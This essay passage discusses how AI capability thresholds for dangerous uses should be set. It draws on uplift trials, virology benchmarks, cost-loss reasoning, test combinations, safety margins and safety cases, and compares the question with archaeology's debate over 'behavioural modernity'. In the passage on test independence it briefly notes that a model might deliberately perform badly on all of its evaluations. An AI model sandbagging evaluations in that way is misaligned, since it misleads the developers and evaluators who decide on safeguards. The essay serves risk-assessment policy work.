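Many capability thresholds concern how much a model could help someone, so even a model that has the knowledge a test measures might not cross one. A human uplift study measures the help directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how well they do.

In a trial that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and where to seek care. AI models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered.

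A similar gap appeared in biology. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and outperformed 94 per cent of the experts. These scores suggest that such a model could guide a beginner through the work, but the test did not measure that.

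Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested that inference in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

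| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

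The main comparison could not have detected a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. If ten people with language models had completed the workflow, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would still not have been statistically significant, though fifteen would have been enough. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence that they gave no help. It is even weaker evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, or about people who already have laboratory skills.

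Written results, such as the plans in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, are a poor substitute for laboratory results. Someone writing a plan can copy a good answer from the screen, but a laboratory worker also has to handle the equipment, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. Anyone who infers from a written test that a model gives practical help is assuming that beginners lack only knowledge.

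### When the result is all that matters

A good reply to much of this is that the tar's usefulness did not depend on anyone's understanding of it. A Neanderthal fixing a blade to a handle had no reason to care whether the tar had come from a clever underground structure or a lucky accident. According to Popular Archaeology's *Neanderthals may have used birch tar for wound care*, tar from every method researchers tried also hindered *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that often infects wounds.

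The same is true of many dangers from AI. If a model gives a would-be attacker a working method, it makes no difference to the victims whether the model reasoned its way there or remembered it from a textbook. Nor does it matter to a hospital whether a model broke into its computers with a new trick or by trying thousands of known ones. Evaluators who dismissed such results as "mere memorisation" would be applying a standard suited to judging whether a system is intelligent, not whether it is safe to release.

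The reply applies only when the test result is itself the harmful thing, or very close to it. A working attack on a realistic copy of a computer network meets that condition fairly well, but a high score on a multiple-choice biology exam does not. The evaluator still has to infer from the exam score what the model could do outside the test, and that inference depends on how the model got the score. If it remembered the questions, it may be no help with a new problem.

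How a model produces a result also affects what else it can do. Memory may be enough to reach Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, because somebody has already worked out how to make them. It is much less likely to be enough for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. An evaluator who finds that a model succeeded by using memorised material therefore has a reason to worry less about CB-2, but little reason to worry less about CB-1.

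The process can also matter for choosing safeguards. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for a set of small models. The models ended up with much less knowledge of the subject and resisted considerable efforts to add it through later training, but they could still use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Filtering therefore works best when the danger comes from information stored in the model. It offers less protection if the model can look the material up or is capable enough to work it out.

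## Should thresholds be kept, and how should they be set?

Most archaeologists now accept that the traits of modern behaviour did not appear all together, but disagree about whether to keep the category. John Shea would drop it. His paper *Homo sapiens is as Homo sapiens was* (2011) concludes that behavioural modernity has "no further value" to research on human origins. He argues in *American Scientist* that researchers have wasted time and money on modernity that they could have spent studying why people lived differently in different places.

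Shea also doubts that *Homo sapiens* with archaic minds ever existed. Anthropologists have searched worldwide for living people with an inborn limit on how varied their behaviour can be, and have found none. He adds that natural selection would soon have removed such people, because stupid people would have fared very badly against competitors and predators. Neither argument is conclusive. Living people all descend from groups that survived, so studying them cannot show what extinct groups were like. And selection removes people with limited abilities only once they have abler people to compete with, who could have appeared early or late.

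Shea would rather measure how much behaviour varied and look for the causes. For example, very small stone tools spread through Africa and Eurasia between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the climate was extremely unstable. They were light to carry, and people could fit them to arrows for hunting or to sickles for cutting grasses. That would explain why the tools spread even if people's minds had not changed.

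In his technical paper, Shea also claims to refute the idea that the earliest *Homo sapiens* varied less in their behaviour than people of the last 50,000 years. His evidence can't support that claim, because a count of five ways of working stone has a ceiling, like a saturated AI test, and cannot register a new kind of net, boat or ritual. In a later talk, summarised in CARTA's *Behavioral Modernity vs. Complexity*, Shea preferred to measure complexity. He thought stone tools had begun to vary in more complex ways after 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, probably because of spoken language. So he does accept that something changed, but he puts the change near the origin of our species.

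Meneganzin (2025), in *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, replies that calls to eliminate the concept are gaining support without a satisfactory justification. She would keep it, because researchers still have a transition to explain, but tidy it up and perhaps rename it. One tidier version is Sterelny's, which uses recent foragers as the comparison. Sterelny and Hiscock apply it by treating lasting differences between neighbours as part of the evidence. People in northern Australia made axes with ground edges and handles while their contemporaries in the south did not, although no obvious barrier separated them. A trait list would count the missing axes against the southerners, but Sterelny and Hiscock see the contrast as a sign that both groups belonged to the kind of distinct, long-lived cultures that foragers have today.

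Shea and Meneganzin disagree less than they seem to. Shea's strongest objection is to sorting people into modern and archaic, and Meneganzin's strongest point is that the archaeological record changed. Archaeologists can try to explain that change without sorting people this way.

### Should AI researchers keep the term AGI?

AI researchers could likewise abandon the term AGI, keep it as a loose label, or report a capability profile instead.

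In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a vague promise of abundance that helps technology executives avoid accountability for the money they spend. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit whoever proposes them. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines it in terms of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". This is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement that it has reached AGI, but a self-serving definition can still be clear enough to test.

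In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as the field's guiding goal more than to the word. They complain that a shared term makes people think they agree when they don't. Researchers use "general" in at least eight senses, such as handling many tasks, many kinds of data, or situations absent from training. A team that promises generality can put off deciding which of these it needs, and the decision becomes harder later, a problem the paper calls "generality debt". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue several specific goals instead.

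They accept that a contested word can be useful. Disagreement about what privacy means, for example, helps people adapt the idea to new technology. If the field does need a shared goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which would be at least as hard to measure as AGI. Their argument for being specific is most convincing when someone has to build or test something.

OpenAI now treats AGI as a loose label. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a report that Greg Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had given the term legal consequences. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. A loose label does little harm when nothing depends on it, though it can hide what people disagree about. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser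 interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so by that standard AGI arrived years ago.

A capability profile is the nearest equivalent to Shea's measured variability. It also avoids two problems that experts raised with ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. Walsh said there would probably never be a single test of something general, and Johnson said no definition was stable enough to judge GPT-6 Astra by. A profile needs neither a single test nor a single definition, although somebody still has to choose which abilities to measure. It is the best of the three options for describing a system, but it gives no guidance on what to do about it.

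According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI did not officially call Astra an AGI. The company could leave that question to users, but it had to decide for itself how securely to store a model that might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

### A boundary in the past and a decision about the future

Ben Goertzel told Musser that human level is "an arbitrary point", since nothing suggests that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. An arbitrary point is a poor boundary between two kinds of mind, but it may still be a useful point at which to act. Many countries let people vote at 18, although the brain doesn't change abruptly at that age. Governments have to set the limit somewhere, and age is easier to check than political maturity.

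An archaeologist's date for the arrival of modern behaviour is a claim about the past that new finds can refute. A safety threshold is a decision about when to act, so it can be badly placed, but evidence that ability rises smoothly does not refute it. Safety thresholds can therefore be kept even though archaeologists were wrong to expect a sharp boundary between modern and earlier behaviour. Their mistake is a reason not to treat a model just below a threshold as a different and harmless kind of thing.

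Archaeologists also had no good way to choose a pass mark. If a list has twelve traits, nobody can say whether six or seven should be enough, because calling a group modern has no particular consequences. With a safety threshold, people can at least estimate how bad each mistake would be and set the threshold accordingly.

### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

Meteorologists use a simple rule for choices such as whether to grit a road before a possible frost. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise occurs with probability p. Using the safeguard costs C for certain, and doing without it costs pL on average. The safeguard is worth using when C is less than pL, or

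p > C/L.

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is a 2 per cent probability of harm. At 1 per cent, the average loss without the safeguard is 0.5, which is half of C. At 5 per cent, it is 2.5, which is more than C. A developer who is 95 per cent sure that a model is harmless can therefore still have good reason to use the safeguard.

The rule depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- The safeguard prevents the whole loss and does no other harm.
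- People can put its cost and the loss on one scale and agree on the probability.
- They care only about the average result.
- They have to choose now and cannot wait for better evidence.
- Whoever pays for the safeguard would also suffer the loss.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the safeguard prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss and the public the rest, it is in the developer's interest to wait until the probability reaches 20 per cent before using the safeguard. Between 2 and 20 per cent, the public would want the safeguard but the developer would lose money by using it. This is a strong reason to give people outside the company a say in setting the threshold.

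Uncertainty about the size of the loss is harder to deal with. If the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 5,000, the average is 2,525 and the line falls to about 0.04 per cent. A guess about the worst case can then matter more than any test result. People who disagree about whether AI could cause an enormous catastrophe will therefore disagree about thresholds even if they agree about what a model can do.

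The same reasoning can justify more than one threshold for a single harm. Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 1,000. Filters that cost 1 would prevent 90 per cent of the loss, and withholding the model, at a cost of 20, would prevent all of it. The filters are worth using once the probability of the harm exceeds about 0.11 per cent, but withholding the model becomes the better choice only above 19 per cent. A cheap safeguard should therefore start at a much lower probability than an expensive one.

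In practice, nobody can estimate such probabilities well. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. They found risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This seems sensible, since it justifies each capability threshold without requiring a new estimate of the chance of catastrophe before every release. But companies would have to publish their reasoning, or outsiders could not tell when a threshold had become too lenient.

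### What should a threshold look like?

**Each type of harm should have its own threshold.** Safeguards against biological weapons and safeguards against hacking differ in cost and in the losses they might prevent, so a single threshold for both would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. But a list of harms can be incomplete because people forget something. A model with moderate ability in several areas might also help with an attack that needs all of them while staying below every threshold. Evaluators therefore need to test models on some complete attacks as well as on separate skills.

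The benefit of adding independent tests depends on how evaluators combine the results. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The safeguard again costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, but in this example a dangerous model is certain to cause that loss if the safeguard is not used.

| Rule for using the safeguard | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Average cost per model |
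|---|---|---|---|
| Always use it, without testing | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| One test flags the model | 20% | 5% | 1.13 |
| Any of three tests flags it | 0.8% | 14% | 0.27 |
| At least two of three flag it | 10% | 0.7% | 0.62 |
| All three flag it | 49% | 0.01% | 2.49 |

Relying on one fairly good test is worse than using the safeguard on every model, because a model that passes still has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, just above the 2 per cent line. Three tests help a great deal, but only if one warning is enough to trigger the safeguard. Requiring all three to give a warning, as someone worried about false alarms might, is the worst rule in the table.

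These figures hold only if the tests fail independently. Three written biology exams would probably share a flaw, because none measures what a beginner could do in a laboratory. A written exam, a laboratory trial and a study of how people use the model would be more independent. Even very different tests can fail together if the evaluators never bring out the model's best performance, or if the model deliberately does badly on all of them.

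**Safety margins.** A warning level should be low enough to allow for the time between tests, the time needed to install safeguards, and measurement error. Suppose evaluators test every three months and safeguards take another three to install. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would grow about 3.2-fold in those six months. Allowing for a 2.3-fold measurement error, which ErnestScribbler treated as plausible in a reanalysis, raises the margin to about 7.3-fold. If a horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, the warning level should be about 14 hours.

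If progress became twice as fast, the margin would have to be about 23-fold and the warning level about 4 hours. A margin works well only while progress follows a trend, so a developer with evidence that the trend has broken should widen the margin without waiting to learn why. The margin also covers only what the test measures, and a time horizon for programming is at best a rough guide to the danger from hacking.

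**Retesting as tools improve.** Better tools can raise a model's score sharply, as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A verdict that a model is below a threshold therefore applies only with the tools evaluators gave it, and it should have an expiry date. Evaluators should also retest whenever much better tools come out. If a developer has published the model's weights, other people can go on improving the tools for years, and the developer cannot add safeguards to copies it no longer controls. The margin for such a model therefore has to cover future tools from the start.

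A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used them for decades. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it is capable of causing one, or that developers can rely on the advice of credible AI advisers. Only the first is mainly about whether a model is below a capability threshold, so safety cases become more useful as models pass their thresholds and developers have to rely on the other three.

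In a safety case, the developer must state its assumptions, which critics can then attack. But the developer usually chooses the evidence too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. Independent reviewers with access to the evidence and some reward for finding faults would help guard against such failures.

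Records of misuse and accidents can reveal dangers that no test covers. They can also show that safeguards have failed, as with Anthropic's inactive classifiers. But a lack of disasters is weak evidence of safety. If disasters occur independently at a constant rate, a year without any is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of up to three a year. Lowering that limit to one every ten years would take 30 years without a disaster. Near misses are more common, so they are more informative if companies report them. Companies should strengthen safeguards after an incident, but should not relax them just because a year has passed without one.

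### Fixed lines or graded judgement?

A fixed line is easy for outsiders to check. If a policy requires a safeguard whenever a model scores above 60 per cent on a named test, anyone with the score can check whether the developer complied. This matters most shortly before a release, when a company has spent a great deal on a model and its competitors are close behind, because commercial pressure can then easily bias a judgement about probability. METR's range for how much AI progress had sped up included values above and below Anthropic's threshold, and with a range that wide, pressure can affect the answer without anyone lying. Fixed lines also make it easier for competitors to trust one another, because each can see whether the others have kept to theirs.

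One objection to fixed thresholds is that developers can aim just below them. A company could train a model with slightly less computing power than a law specifies, or leave out an optional tool during a test. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, and if one is set at 60 per cent, models that score 59 and 61 face quite different rules. Graded judgement avoids these problems because evaluators can consider everything they know, including evidence that the policy's writers didn't expect. Archaeologists had good reason to move towards graded judgement, since a group's full record is more informative than its score on a checklist.

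Archaeologists can stop once they have described a group, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model and whether to switch on a safeguard. Even the most careful graded assessment therefore ends in a yes or a no. Relying on judgement still leaves a threshold, but lets people set it after seeing which side the model is on.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take effort to write in advance, while vague standards take effort each time they are applied, so rules are better when similar cases come up often. Major AI releases are fairly rare and differ a great deal, which favours judgement about what a model can do. But fixed rules suit the questions that come up with every release, such as when to test, who sees the results and what happens if they are inconclusive. A policy could require a test every three months and stronger safeguards whenever evaluators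 cannot rule out a capability, and still let them judge what the evidence shows.

A developer might also be allowed to add safeguards on its own judgement at any time, but need an outside reviewer's agreement to remove them. Under the cost-loss figures above, a mistaken safeguard costs 1 and a mistaken omission costs up to 50, so it is reasonable to make safeguards harder to remove than to add. This rule would sometimes keep a useful model off the market for longer than necessary. It could also discourage developers from adding safeguards they were unsure about, because they might not be able to remove them later. An automatic review date would reduce that problem.

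Developers will still have to change thresholds, because some will turn out to be ambiguous or badly placed. A simple protection is to apply any relaxation only to models they have not yet tested. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4, released eight days later, would have had to meet the old standard.
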